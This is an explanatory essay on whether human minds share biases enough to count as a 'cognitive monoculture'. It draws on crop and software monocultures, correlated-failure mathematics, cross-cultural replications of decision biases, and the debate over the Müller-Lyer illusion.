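# Whether humanity is already a cognitive monoculture of shared biases

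## The claim that humanity is already a cognitive monoculture

In farming, a monoculture is a single variety of one crop grown across a whole field or region. A cognitive monoculture is a population of minds so alike that what defeats one defeats most of them. Writers usually worry about this in minds that do not exist yet, such as a large population of copies of a handful of people. Some reply that humanity already is a cognitive monoculture and always has been, because people everywhere misjudge things in the same ways, believe the same kinds of propaganda and lose money to the same tricks. On this view, a population of copies would be little worse than the present one.

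### Crops and software

The best-known warning from farming is the Irish potato famine of 1845–9. According to the computer-security specialist Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, the Irish planted only one variety, and a single rot destroyed the genetically identical plants. He contrasts them with South American farmers, who traditionally grew hundreds of varieties.

In 2000, Youyong Zhu and colleagues published a trial in *Nature* from the Chinese province of Yunnan that, unlike a famine, had a control group. Farmers there grew a glutinous (sticky) rice that sells well but is easily infected by a fungus called rice blast, and a hybrid rice that mostly resists it. In the trial, they planted four rows of the hybrid between each row of the glutinous rice and kept single-variety fields for comparison (Berkelaar 2004). Blast on the glutinous rice was 94% less severe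 in the mixed fields, and its yield was 89% higher, according to Rice Today, the magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which organised the project. Oregon State University's *Researchers Cite New Planting System to Fight Rice Disease* (2000) reports that growers who had sprayed fungicide three to eight times a year sprayed once in the first year and not at all in the second.

Mixing varieties helped partly because of how the plants stood in the field, not only because they differed genetically. The glutinous plants stand 35 to 40 cm taller than the hybrid, and Zhu, Fang and colleagues (2005) later found that at eight in the morning dew covered 84% of the leaf area in single-variety fields and 36% in mixed ones. They judged the drier leaves a substantial part of the protection. Spores also had further to travel between susceptible plants. Berkelaar notes that not every pairing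 of varieties worked.

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) made the argument about software famous by attacking the dominance of Microsoft's operating system. (Its publisher was a trade association that had already warned against Microsoft during the American antitrust case.) Windows then made up 94% of the consumer client software sold in the United States. Computers that run the same system have the same flaws, and an attack is a message that exploits them. The worms Nimda and Slammer, programs that spread by themselves from machine to machine, could therefore spread with little guesswork about their next target. Geer and colleagues argued that spare machines protect against random faults, but that "having more computers with the same vulnerabilities cannot help" against an attack that can reach them all, so protection requires different kinds of machine.

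Two years later, Geer's *monoculture on the back of the envelope* estimated the danger. If each of a firm's *y* computers has a chance *x* of infection over some period, the chance that at least one is infected is 1 − (1 − *x*)^*y*. That chance reaches one half when *x* is about 1 in 7,200 for a firm with 5,000 computers, and about 1 in 144,000 for a firm with 100,000. The calculation assumes that one infected computer infects all the others. If so, each additional computer raises the risk that the whole firm is infected.

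It often does not hold, as Schneier, who had signed the 2003 report, later stressed. The Storm worm infected between one and ten million of its billion-plus possible victims, at most about 1%. Computers with the same operating system sat behind different firewalls, ran different antivirus programs and had different patches installed. Schneier added that diversity takes money and expertise, and that a little of it doesn't help much, since "two is little better than one". In the rice trial, however, two varieties were enough because one of them resisted the fungus. The number of kinds seems to matter less than whether they differ in how vulnerable they are to the attack.

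### The terms

A bias is an error in judgement that consistently goes in the same direction. For example, people who renovate a kitchen tend to expect the work to finish sooner than it does. Averaging many people's guesses removes individual biases, which differ from person to person, but not shared biases, which push a whole population's guesses in the same direction.

A vulnerability is a feature of a mind that lets some input cause a harmful belief or act. One example is a readiness to obey callers who sound official. An exploit is an input that uses a vulnerability, such as a phone call in which a supposed bank clerk tells a customer to move her savings to a "safe" account. An exploit need not be designed. For example, a rumour that a bank is failing can lead customers to empty the bank.

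An original is the individual mind from which copies come. A copy is a mind that starts with the same structure, memories and dispositions as its original and may then diverge. Similarly, if a school sets up thirty laptops from one master machine, the laptops have identical files on the first morning but differ by the end of term.

Nobody has yet copied a human mind. Writers who discuss the possibility have in mind a whole-brain emulation, a computer program that would reproduce a particular person's brain closely enough to think and act as that person would. Anyone who held the program's file could duplicate it, memories included. The economist Robin Hanson has imagined an entire economy of such copies.

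### The argument in four premises

Different writers have supplied the parts of the argument, which put together are these:

1. People share biases.
2. Shared biases are shared vulnerabilities.
3. Differences between individuals and between cultures give little protection.
4. So a population copied from a few originals would be little worse off than humanity is now.

The last line is the conclusion, but it also makes a claim about copies that could be false even if everything above it is true.

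The boldest support for the premise that people share biases comes from evolutionary theory. Tooby and Cosmides (1990), in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual*, note that a complicated organ, including a mental one, needs many genes working together, and that sexual reproduction shuffles two parents' genes in every child. If the necessary genes varied much from person to person, hardly any child would inherit the full set, so they argue that natural selection must have made the basic design nearly universal. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calculates that six interdependent genes, each at a frequency of 10%, would occur together about once in a million times. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008), he concludes, "We must all be very nearly clones".

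This argument supports a shared design of the mind better than it supports shared biases. Tooby and Cosmides themselves distinguish the inborn mechanisms, which they take to be universal, from the behaviour those mechanisms produce in different surroundings. A female ant's inherited design, for example, lets her become either a worker or a queen, depending on her diet. They also accept that parts of the design vary in degree, as stomachs vary in size. A bias might easily vary in the same way, present in everyone but far stronger in some people. Sotala (2010), in *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind*, a reply on the same website as Yudkowsky's essay, reports Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending's argument that minor adaptations can spread quickly through a population and have powerful effects, even if there has been too little time for new complex ones. Researchers would have to measure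 how similar people's biases are, because the theory alone cannot establish it.

Fraud is the obvious evidence for the premise that shared biases are shared vulnerabilities. In an article on the website of VUB, the Dutch-speaking university in Brussels, its professor Vincent Ginis describes scams, clickbait and large-scale A/B testing (showing different versions of a message to different people and keeping the one that works) as brute-force attacks on the human mind. The attackers work by trial and error and need no deep understanding of how people think. They end up with a chosen exploit, one picked because it worked on the population in question. But a swindle can be profitable when only one person in ten thousand sends money. The size of the fraud industry is therefore good evidence that there are exploits for a great many people, but very little evidence that any single exploit works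 on most of them, which is what a monoculture requires.

An analogy from Tooby and Cosmides, drawn for another purpose, helps to assess the premise that differences between people give little protection. Three houses have the same layout, but one is wood, one brick and one stone, so termites that eat the first cannot eat the others. Tooby and Cosmides argue that human bodies likewise share a basic design, while their proteins differ from person to person because those differences help protect against parasites. Variety among people gives little protection against propaganda and fraud if these exploit the mind's shared design, but a good deal if they exploit what a particular person believes, remembers, fears and wants. Schneier's example of computers that run one operating system with a thousand different set-ups suggests that individual differences can matter even when the underlying design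 is the same.

The same theory gives a reason to doubt the conclusion about copies. Tooby and Cosmides hold that almost no long-lived animals reproduce by cloning because a parasite that evolves a way past one host's defences can also get past those of every genetically identical host. Copies of one mind would share the basic design common to all humans and, at the start, the details that normally differ between people. The theory concerns proteins and disease, and extending it to beliefs is only an analogy. Still, anyone who holds that copies would be little worse off has to say that, for minds, weaknesses in the common design matter and weaknesses in the individual details do not.

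### The opposite view

The historical record counts against the whole argument. No known event has convinced everyone. Witch-hunts, stock-market bubbles, war fevers and totalitarian states all left some people who did not believe, or who conformed only in public, and those people could correct the others afterwards. Priests, salesmen, swindlers and dictators have had thousands of years and strong motives to find words that no one can resist. If humans shared a weakness as uniform as the Irish potato's vulnerability to blight, someone should have found it by now.

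The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier offers a mechanism that would explain the record. People reject messages that clash with what they already believe, unless the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. Mercier argues in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?* that this makes them largely immune to mass persuasion, and that propaganda, political campaigns and advertising nearly always fail. He makes the same case in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), and in an interview with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours he argued that people are, if anything, too hard to influence. Mercier (2017) also reviews popular beliefs about persuasion, including the idea that propaganda gave the Nazis their obedient soldiers.

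People share the defence Mercier describes, so his case does not contradict the premise that human minds have one design. But their beliefs differ, so a message that clashes with one person's beliefs fits another's, and the population splits over it. Copies fresh from one original would hold the same beliefs and trust the same sources, so they would tend to accept or reject the message together. On his account, then, humanity is safer than the argument implies, and copies may be a good deal less safe than humanity.

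The historical record also has gaps. If everyone had made the same error, nobody would have recorded it as an error, and if an event had killed everyone, no historians would have been left to describe it. Some dissenters may also have escaped because they lived too far away for the message to reach them, so their escape is weak evidence that they thought differently.

### Three things the word can mean

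People who disagree about whether humanity is a cognitive monoculture often mean different things by the term. One meaning is that people have similar average biases, so across many occasions most of them err in the same direction. Most drivers, for example, underestimate the distance they need to stop on a wet road. This kind of similarity is relevant to premise 1, that people share biases, but it is compatible with a great deal of safety because the drivers who share the error do not all crash at the same time.

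Whether minds fail at the same moment is a separate question, as when thick fog on a motorway can wreck fifty cars at once. Failure correlation measures how strongly one mind's failure in a situation predicts another's, on a scale from 0 (independent) to 1 (always together). It bears on premise 2 (shared biases are shared vulnerabilities) and premise 4 (copies would be little worse off) because a population recovers far more easily from scattered failures than from simultaneous ones.

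*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), a preprint, reports both a shared bias and correlated errors among AI systems. Three language models from three companies forecast 568 questions whose answers were already settled. All three overestimated the chance that the answer would be yes, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. Their errors on individual questions correlated at 0.77, compared with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro quotes from earlier research on human forecasters. The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. Spiro measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, and on that measure two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would correlate at 1, since their errors would depend only on what happened. Some of the 0.77 must therefore come from the questions, and the human range comes from separate work, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

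People who share a culture have the same language, schoolbooks, news and heroes. Shared culture bears on premise 3, that individual and cultural differences give little protection. A false report in a newspaper that everyone reads may mislead them all, even if their minds are very different. People with very similar minds can still belong to different cultures, and a slogan that moves one group may then mean nothing to another. Ten originals from ten countries would bring ten cultures, while copies of a single original would all begin with the same one, down to the childhood stories.

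## How to measure whether minds fail together

Engineers had to measure whether computer programs fail together long before anyone asked the same about people. Spare computers don't help if they all run the same faulty program, so from the late 1970s some designers asked separate teams to write their own versions of a program without talking to one another, then chose each output by a vote among the versions. They hoped that two programs that each failed once in a thousand runs would fail together only once in a million.

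*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) showed that it was too optimistic to assume that programs written by separate teams fail independently, even if the teams never communicate. The paper was about software for NASA, but the same mathematics applies to people drawn at random from a population and placed in the same situation.

### From hard situations to a correlation

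Let θ(*x*) be the share of people who fail in situation *x*. Failing means forming the harmful belief or taking the harmful action in question, such as believing a false report or giving bank details to a swindler. If six in ten people who receive a certain phone call hand over their details, θ for that call is 0.6. Let *p* be the average of θ over all the situations people meet, weighted by how often each occurs. Then *p* is the chance that a random person fails in a random situation.

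In a hypothetical population, 90% of situations cause 2% of people to fail, and the other 10% cause 60% to fail. The probability that a random person fails in a random situation is *p* = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.078.

Now draw two people at random and put them both in situation *x*. Each fails with chance θ(*x*). If neither consults or copies the other, the chance that both fail is θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)². To find how often two people fail together in general, Eckhardt and Lee averaged this over all situations. The average of a squared quantity always equals the square of its average plus its variance, so:

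P(both fail) = E[θ²] = *p*² + Var(θ)

E[ ] is the average over situations, and Var(θ) is the variance, the average squared distance of θ from *p*. If people failed independently, the probability that two fail together would be just *p*². In the invented population *p*² is 0.0061, but E[θ²] is 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.0364. Two people who don't influence each other therefore fail together about six times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

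Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time in one condition and 60% in another. If someone picks the condition at random and tosses both coins, each lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails with probability 0.26 instead of 0.25. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) explain in *Modelling software design diversity* that one failure is evidence of a hard situation, in which a second failure is also likely. In the invented population, learning that one person failed raises the chance that the other did from 7.8% to 47%.

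To turn this into a correlation, score each person 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The covariance of two people's scores is the chance that both fail minus *p*², which is Var(θ). Each score has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*). Dividing the covariance by this variance gives the failure correlation, written ρ ("rho"):

ρ = Var(θ) / (*p*(1 − *p*))

For the invented population that is 0.0303 / 0.0719, or about 0.42.

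If every situation is equally hard, θ never varies and ρ is 0. Eckhardt and Lee prove that a population's failures can be independent only in this case. Whether failures are independent has nothing to do with how often people fail. If 40% of people failed in every situation, ρ would be 0. A population that rarely failed could still have a high ρ if its failures all came in the same few situations.

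Exact copies that always respond alike are at the other end of the scale. In any situation either all of them fail or none do, so θ is always 0 or 1. Squaring 0 or 1 changes nothing, so E[θ²] equals *p*, the variance is *p* − *p*², and ρ is 1. Real copies would probably have a ρ somewhat below 1 because of occasion noise, the variation in one person's answers from one time to another. A copy might open a fraudulent email when tired and delete it when rested.

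Littlewood and colleagues doubt that anyone could estimate θ for a real piece of software, because that would take a great many independently written versions of the same program. People are easier to study, because a psychologist can put the same question to a thousand of them. The share who get it wrong is an estimate of θ for that question. With only ten respondents, luck would make some questions look harder and others easier than they are, which inflates the variance and therefore ρ.

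### Two cultures

The argument that humanity is already a monoculture includes the premise that cultural differences give little protection. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, provide a way to state that premise exactly. They considered teams that had to use different methods, such as different programming languages, so that an input that was hard for one team might be easy for another. Replace the two methods with two cultures, and let θA(*x*) and θB(*x*) be the shares of people in cultures A and B who fail in situation *x*. Draw one person from each:

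P(both fail) = *p*A × *p*B + Cov(θA, θB)

The covariance is positive if the two cultures tend to find the same situations hard, negative if situations that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, and zero if there is neither tendency.

Suppose that half of all fraudulent calls come from a supposed official and half from a supposed cousin in trouble. In culture A, 30% of people fall for the official and 10% for the cousin, and in culture B the figures are reversed. In each culture, people fall for 20% of calls on average. Two people from the same culture are both fooled by 5% of calls (the average of 0.3² and 0.1²). If their errors were independent, the figure would be 4% (0.2 × 0.2). A person from A and a person from B are both fooled by only 3% of calls (0.3 × 0.1), so the covariance of their errors is −0.01. If both cultures had the same weakness for officials, a mixed pair would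 be fooled together as often as two people from the same culture.

Negative covariance does occur in software. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes separately written programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. In some pairs, a mistake in one program could only make an output wrongly 1, while the matching mistake in the other could only make it wrongly 0, so these mistakes never made both programs wrong at once. Similarly, a juror who errs only by convicting the innocent will never be wrong about the same defendant as a juror who errs only by acquitting the guilty.

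Littlewood and colleagues suspect that such cases may be little more than a curiosity and expect covariances to be positive in practice. Even then, mixing cultures helps in a limited sense. Because (θA − θB)² is never negative, a mixed pair fails together no more often than AA and BB pairs do on average. But it can fail together more often than the better of those two pairs. If people in culture B are easier to fool about everything, two As may be safer than an A and a B, however different the cultures are.

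Littlewood and Miller also worked out how to divide a limited number of methods among a group that needs only one member to get the answer right. If the methods are equally good, the group should use all of them as evenly as possible. By the same reasoning, a group of five people from three equally reliable cultures should be split two, two and one, not three, one and one.

### The effective number of minds

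Failure correlation also limits how much a larger population helps. Score the failures of *n* people as before, and let *s*² be the variance of each score. The sum of the scores has a variance of *ns*² from the individual scores plus *n*(*n* − 1)ρ*s*² from the pairs. Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average score, *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*. The average of *m* independent scores has a variance of *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of minds, the number of fully independent minds that would give the same protection as the actual population:

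effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

As *n* grows, this number approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, ten people count as 5.3 independent minds, a hundred count as 9.2, and eight billion count as 10. With a correlation of 0.3 the ceiling is about 3, and for the invented population it is 2.4. Clemen and Winkler (1985) similarly found, in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, that a set of dependent information sources, such as expert forecasts, is worth the same as a smaller number of independent ones.

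Researchers who use language models as judges have started to report how many independent judges a panel is equivalent to. In one task in Kohli's *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.18 independent judges, and adding more models with the same average correlation could not have raised that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models with a correlation of 0.206 counted as 3.51 independent judges, even when their verdict was unanimous.

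Kohli also credits human annotators with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. This comparison may make people look better than they are, because the datasets use the majority view of 100 human annotators as the correct answer. If most people made the same mistake about an item, that mistake would count as correct.

The effective number describes how much averaging helps, but it can badly understate the risk of rare joint failures. Eckhardt and Lee considered a hypothetical population of programs that fail on average about twice in 10,000 inputs, with no input causing more than 10% of them to fail. By the formulas above, the failure correlation is only about 0.03, and five such programs count as 4.5 independent ones. Yet a majority vote among the five reduces the failure rate only about a hundredfold, when it would reduce it more than a hundred-thousandfold if they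 failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee doubted that one correlation could capture how programs fail together, and preferred to work with the whole distribution of θ. The same problem applies to people, because two populations with the same ρ can differ in how many situations make nearly everyone fail.

### Dissenters and majorities

The table compares three populations whose members each fail 7.8% of the time on average. In the first, every situation is equally hard. In the second, the invented population, a few situations are much harder than the rest. The third consists of copies of one person drawn at random from the invented population, so its members always respond alike.

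| | Equally hard situations | Varied people | Copies of one original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two members both fail | 0.6% | 3.6% | 7.8% |
| Failure correlation | 0 | 0.42 | 1 |
| Ceiling on the effective number | none | 2.4 | 1 |
| Majority of a very large population fails | practically never | 10% | 7.8% |
| Everyone in a very large population fails | practically never | practically never | 7.8% |

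The majority of varied people fails more often than the copies do. In a large varied population, the share who fail in any situation is very close to θ, which is 2% in the easy situations and 60% in the hard ones. The majority is therefore wrong in every hard situation, or 10% of the time. The copies fail only if their original does. In a hard situation there is a 40% chance that the original gets it right, in which case all the copies do too.

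Eckhardt and Lee found that as the number of voters grows, the majority's failure rate approaches the share of situations in which more than half the population fails, plus half the share in which exactly half fails. If 40% of people would get a situation wrong, a large group's majority vote will almost always get it right, but if 60% would, the vote will almost always get it wrong.

Small groups can still benefit from voting. In the invented population, a majority of three random people fails 6.6% of the time, less often than one person alone. A majority of fifteen fails 7.9% of the time, slightly more often than one person, and the rate climbs towards 10% as the group grows. Eckhardt and Lee found the same pattern in one of their examples, where adding programs first made the vote more reliable, then less reliable than a single program.

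Eckhardt and Lee also gave a condition under which a majority vote is at least as good as a single voter on average. Situations in which 40% of voters fail must be at least as common as situations in which 60% fail, situations in which 30% fail must be at least as common as those in which 70% fail, and so on. The invented population violates this condition because it has situations in which 60% fail but none in which 40% fail. Eckhardt and Lee thought that violations serious enough to make voting worse than a single program were probably very unlikely in software. Whether people meet many situations that most of them get wrong is an empirical question.

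An older argument for trusting large groups comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, who proved in 1785 that if voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that it takes unjustified premises to conclude that huge groups are infallible, but not to conclude that larger groups are more reliable. In the invented population, reliability increases with group size only from one person to three.

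Variety is much better at preserving people who get things right. The chance that *n* random people all fail is E[θ^*n*], the average of θ^*n*. For ten people from the invented population, it is about 0.06%, compared with 7.8% for ten copies of one person. This chance falls towards zero as the population grows, unless everyone fails in some situations. So variety almost guarantees that any large population has dissenters, but not that its majority is right. The dissenters may be able to correct the others after a recoverable error, and they are the ones who survive a fatal one.

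The 7.8% for copies is an average over possible originals, and θ does not show which people fail. Suppose that in the invented population the same 60% of people fail in every hard situation and the other 40% never do. Copies of someone from the first group would fail 11.8% of the time, and copies of someone from the second only 1.8%. The choice of model also mattered among Kohli's judges, where the best single model scored 84.2% on one dataset and the vote of all nine scored 77.7%. But Kohli could identify the best model only because the right answers were already available, and nobody choosing an original would know in advance which situations its copies would face.

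### What the measure leaves out

People's failures can be highly correlated even if they don't share a bias. Bishop describes how programs with unrelated mistakes can fail at the same moments. If a program outputs 1 whenever any one of several conditions is true, a mistake in calculating one condition doesn't show as long as another is true. When all the others are false, different mistakes in several programs show up at once. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that seemingly unrelated faults also caused some of the coincident failures in separately written programs. Similarly, a night without sleep might make one driver reckless and another inattentive, so both are more likely to crash that morning.

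The measure also counts all failures equally. Someone who sends a swindler £20 and someone who sends a swindler their life savings count as one failure each. A population that often makes small mistakes together could have the same ρ as one that occasionally makes disastrous ones together. Researchers could calculate θ separately for serious failures, though these are rare and hard to study.

The derivation assumes that once two people are in the same situation, one person's failure does not affect the other's chance of failing. Rumours, fashions and panics break this assumption. In a bank run, some customers join the queue only because others are queuing, so more people act on the rumour than would have believed it if they had heard it alone. Geer's estimate for computer networks assumes the opposite, that one infected machine infects all the others. Human populations presumably lie somewhere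 in between. Contact can also reduce failures, because people warn one another.

Both *p* and ρ depend on which situations people meet and how often. Littlewood and colleagues make the same point about software, whose reliability can vary considerably from one user to another. The calculations above suit a random hazard, one that nobody chose with the population's weaknesses in mind. A swindler would choose the situations where people are most likely to fail. If he could put the invented population into its hard situations every time, 60% of people would fail on each occasion. Every situation would then be equally hard, so the variance of θ would be zero and the failure correlation would fall from 0.42 to 0, even though people would be failing almost eight times as often. A low correlation is therefore reassuring only if *p* is also low, and neither figure, when measured on random hazards,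 can predict how a population would fare against an exploit chosen to target its weaknesses.

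## Which biases are found across cultures, and how far culture changes them

Psychologists discovered most of the well-known biases by testing students in a few rich countries. *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), by Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan, criticised this reliance on subjects it called WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. It cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of the people studied came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12% of the world's population. If these people are unusual, people elsewhere may not share their biases.

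Some of the findings that Henrich and his colleagues collected vary widely between societies. In the ultimatum game, one player offers another a share of a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. American students typically offer a little under half and often refuse offers far below that. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter on average and almost never refused. Languages also differ in how they describe location. Speakers of Guugu Yimithirr, in Australia, describe a cup as north of a plate where an English speaker would say it is left of the plate.

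Making a low offer or thinking in compass directions is not an error, though. People could differ widely in what they want and notice and still make the same mistakes. To find out whether they do, researchers have to repeat the classic bias experiments in many countries.

### Choices about risk

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published one of the most influential sets of such experiments in 1979. In one question, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. In another, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second question only divides both chances in the first by four, so by the standard theory of rational choice, anyone who chooses the 3,000 in one should choose it in the other. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people give extra weight to certainty, and they built this and several similar patterns into prospect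 theory.

Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, put 17 of the 20 questions from the original 1979 study to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, with sums converted into local currencies. People in 1979 had shown a clear preference on 16 of the 17 questions, and the new respondents, taken together, showed the same preference on 15 of those. People gave extra weight to certainty in every country, but this effect was often weaker than in 1979, as were 77% of the effects overall. On the question about 20% and 25% chances, for example, people now split almost evenly.

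Results varied much more by question than by country. The share of questions that gave the original result ranged from 69% to 94% across countries, while the share of countries that gave it ranged from 15% to 100% across questions. The least reliable pattern was the reflection effect, the tendency to avoid risks when there is something to gain and take them when there is something to lose. One of the comparisons that test for it gave the original result in only 16% of countries. So people in different countries largely shared the more reliable biases, and the reflection effect was unreliable nearly everywhere.

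Even a bias found in all 19 countries is missing from many people's answers. Ruggeri and colleagues looked at pairs of related choices and found that 47% fitted prospect theory but not the standard theory of rational choice, 44% fitted both, and 9% fitted neither. The replication therefore supports the claim that the average person leans the same way everywhere, but not the much stronger claim that everyone does.

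The sample also limits what the replication can show about humanity. Fourteen of the 19 countries are in Europe and none is in Africa. Two thirds of the participants had been to university, and their median age was 29. Young graduates in Oslo and Santiago probably have more in common than the average Norwegian and the average Chilean do.

### Choices about waiting

*The globalizability of temporal discounting* (Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues, 2022) is a later study by many of the same researchers that covered much more of the world. Temporal discounting means valuing a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. In the study, 13,629 people in 61 countries chose between sooner and later sums of money. Americans, for instance, first chose between $500 now and $550 in a year. Those who took the $500 were then offered $600 in a year and, if they still refused to wait, $750. In every country,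 the immediate sum was about a tenth of the average monthly household income.

The researchers used all of each person's answers to give them a score from 0 (most patient) to 19 (least patient). National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina. But people within each country differed so much that differences between countries explained at most 20% of the variation in scores.

The researchers also looked for five anomalies, each a pattern of choices that are hard to reconcile. Someone who would rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but would also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year, is impatient about gains and patient about losses. This was the most common anomaly in 49 of the 61 countries, and 40% of all participants showed it. Someone who prefers $500 now to $550 in a year, but $550 in two years to $500 in one, shows present bias. Each anomaly occurred in every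 country, and country differences explained only 2% to 8% of the variation, with the highest figure for present bias.

This is the best evidence here for shared biases, but it also shows that they are far from a monoculture. Only 54% of participants showed any of the anomalies, and only 2% showed four. About six in ten people would not show even the most common anomaly.

Some of the differences between countries probably come from people's circumstances rather than from how they think. People discounted future money more heavily where incomes were lower, inequality was greater and, above all, inflation was extreme. When prices double every few months, taking the money now is sensible. A Japanese person who moved to a country with hyperinflation might soon make much the same choices as the locals.

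The choices were hypothetical, and the researchers recruited mostly online, which favoured younger and better-educated people. They excluded nearly half of the 25,877 people who responded, often for failing an attention check, answering too fast or not finishing. Any careless respondents who remained would have made random, inconsistent choices in every country, which would make the anomalies look more widespread and the countries more similar than they are.

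### Effects from the rest of psychology

*Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello, O'Donnell and colleagues, 2018) repeated 28 psychological findings, some classic and some recent. Each was tested on about half of 125 samples, which together contained 15,305 people from 36 countries and territories. Only 15 of the 28 findings gave a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Effect sizes varied more from one finding to another than across samples and settings, and they differed little between WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) samples and less WEIRD ones.

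That result suggests that when a psychology experiment fails to replicate in one country, cultural differences usually aren't the reason. But 13 of the findings did not replicate, and an effect that hardly exists anywhere cannot vary much from place to place. The lack of variation is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if all 28 had been solid biases.

### The Müller-Lyer illusion

The best-known case for the other side is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which the German sociologist Franz Müller-Lyer described in 1889. Two lines are equally long, but one ends in arrowheads and the other in fins that splay outwards, and the line with the splayed fins looks longer. People still see the illusion after measuring the lines, so it seems like a good candidate for a bias built into everyone.

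In the 1950s and 1960s, Marshall Segall and his colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people from 16 groups in Africa, the Philippines and the United States, among other places. They showed each person 12 versions of the drawing, varying the difference in length between the two lines, and asked which line was longer. They measured susceptibility by how often each person chose the line that the illusion makes look longer. Americans in Evanston, Illinois, were highly susceptible. Many of the non-Western groups were less so, and the San, hunter-gatherers of southern Africa, hardly seemed to see the illusion.

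Segall and his colleagues suggested that the cause was growing up among rectangular rooms and buildings, which teaches people to read corners as signs of depth. In the psychologist Richard Gregory's explanation, the splayed fins resemble the far corner of a room, where the walls meet the floor and ceiling, so the brain takes the line between them to be further away and makes it look longer to compensate. Someone who grew up without such corners would never have learned to do this. Henrich, Heine and Norenzayan made the illusion their leading example and called it "a kind of culturally evolved by-product".

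If they were right, the first premise would be much weaker. A bias that had seemed common to all humans would be specific to people who live in boxlike buildings, and many other biases might also be limited to particular groups.

Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly does not cause the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line with splayed fins looks longer than an equal line with inward-pointing fins. Guppies trained to swim to the longer of two lines for food chose the line with splayed fins when the two were equal. Pigeons, parakeets, horses, capuchin monkeys and lizards also seem to see the illusion. It persists when curves or dots replace the fins. Blindfolded people who ran a finger over raised versions of the lines misjudged them about as badly as people who looked at them, and people blind from birth misjudge the raised lines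 too.

Surgeons in India removed a cataract from one eye of each of nine children, aged 8 to 16, who had been born with dense cataracts. Within hours of the bandage coming off, all nine saw the Müller-Lyer illusion. In a 2022 reply, Henrich and colleagues objected that the sample was tiny, that the test was crude and that the children might have had some sight when they were younger. Amir and Firestone answer that each child judged several versions of the drawing, and that if the children had been guessing, all nine would have seen the illusion only once in 512 times. Some people with no sensitivity to light also misjudge the lines when they feel a raised version of the drawing, so the touch experiments are better evidence against the objection about early sight than the cataract study is.

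Amir and Firestone also went back to the field data and found them much messier than the textbooks suggest. Segall's team relied on interpreters and worried about what the interpreters had conveyed. One tester admitted to an urge to correct unexpected answers. The team also discarded many respondents, in some groups more than half, for reasons such as always choosing the line that the illusion favours. With them included, the Zulu, many of whom lived in round houses, came out closer to the Western groups. The Bété of the Ivory Coast lived in rectangular houses and were among the least susceptible. In 1905 the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers reported that two forest peoples of India, the Urali and the Sholaga, saw the illusion more strongly than English people did.

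These arguments are strong against the claim that culture creates the illusion, since animals and newly sighted children did not learn it from Western architecture. They are weaker against the claim that culture changes its strength, because poor field data leave open whether groups differ. Amir and Firestone call for new and better cross-cultural tests.

### Newer evidence from Namibia

New tests soon supported a role for culture. In *Beyond Muller-Lyer*, Kroupin, Davis and colleagues (2025) used several illusions to compare city people in Britain and the United States with people in a developing Namibian town and in rural Namibian villages. They dispute Amir and Firestone's conclusion and report profound differences, including in some kinds of perception that vision scientists had assumed to be universal.

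People can see either rectangles or circles in the Coffer illusion. The preprint *Major urban-rural differences in perception of a visual illusion* reports that 97% of British and American participants saw only rectangles or saw rectangles first. Among the Himba, a people of Namibia, 96% of those from traditional villages saw only circles or saw circles first. According to blue News, a third group gave more mixed answers, with 19% seeing only circles, 67% circles first and 13% rectangles first.

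The Coffer pattern contains both shapes, so seeing one first is a habit of attention, not an error. Amir and Pitt's *What does it mean for culture to 'shape' cognition?* (2026) distinguishes cultures that favour one way of thinking while leaving the alternatives intact from cultures that cause people to lose the alternatives. People who see circles first and rectangles afterwards can still see both. The difference in what people see first doesn't show what causes it, and Scientific American's *Why a Classic Psychology Theory about Vision Has Fallen Apart* notes that researchers would need more evidence to attribute it to the shape of people's houses.

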